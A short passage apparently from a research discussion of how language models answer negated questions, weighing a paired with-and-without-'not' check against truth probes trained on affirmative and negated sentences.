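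The trigger would have to detect what "not" applies to, as well as the word itself. A fair test would include questions such as "What is the capital of Spain, if not Barcelona?" The familiar answer, "Madrid", is still correct there, and a rule that steers the model away from the familiar answer whenever "not" appears could make it answer wrongly.

A simpler check than a probe could decide when to withhold an answer. If a question has only one correct answer, software can run the model on it with and without the "not" and flag the reply if the two answers match. This would catch every case where the model answers "Madrid" both times, but it requires running the model twice and removing the negation correctly. A probe would be worth using if it avoided the second run, or if it also caught wrong answers that change when the "not" is removed.

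When a model judges whether statements are true, a truth probe could check its judgments. The probe would have to be trained on both affirmative and negated sentences, as Bao and colleagues' probe was for question answering. Otherwise, it might mark the model's errors as correct.
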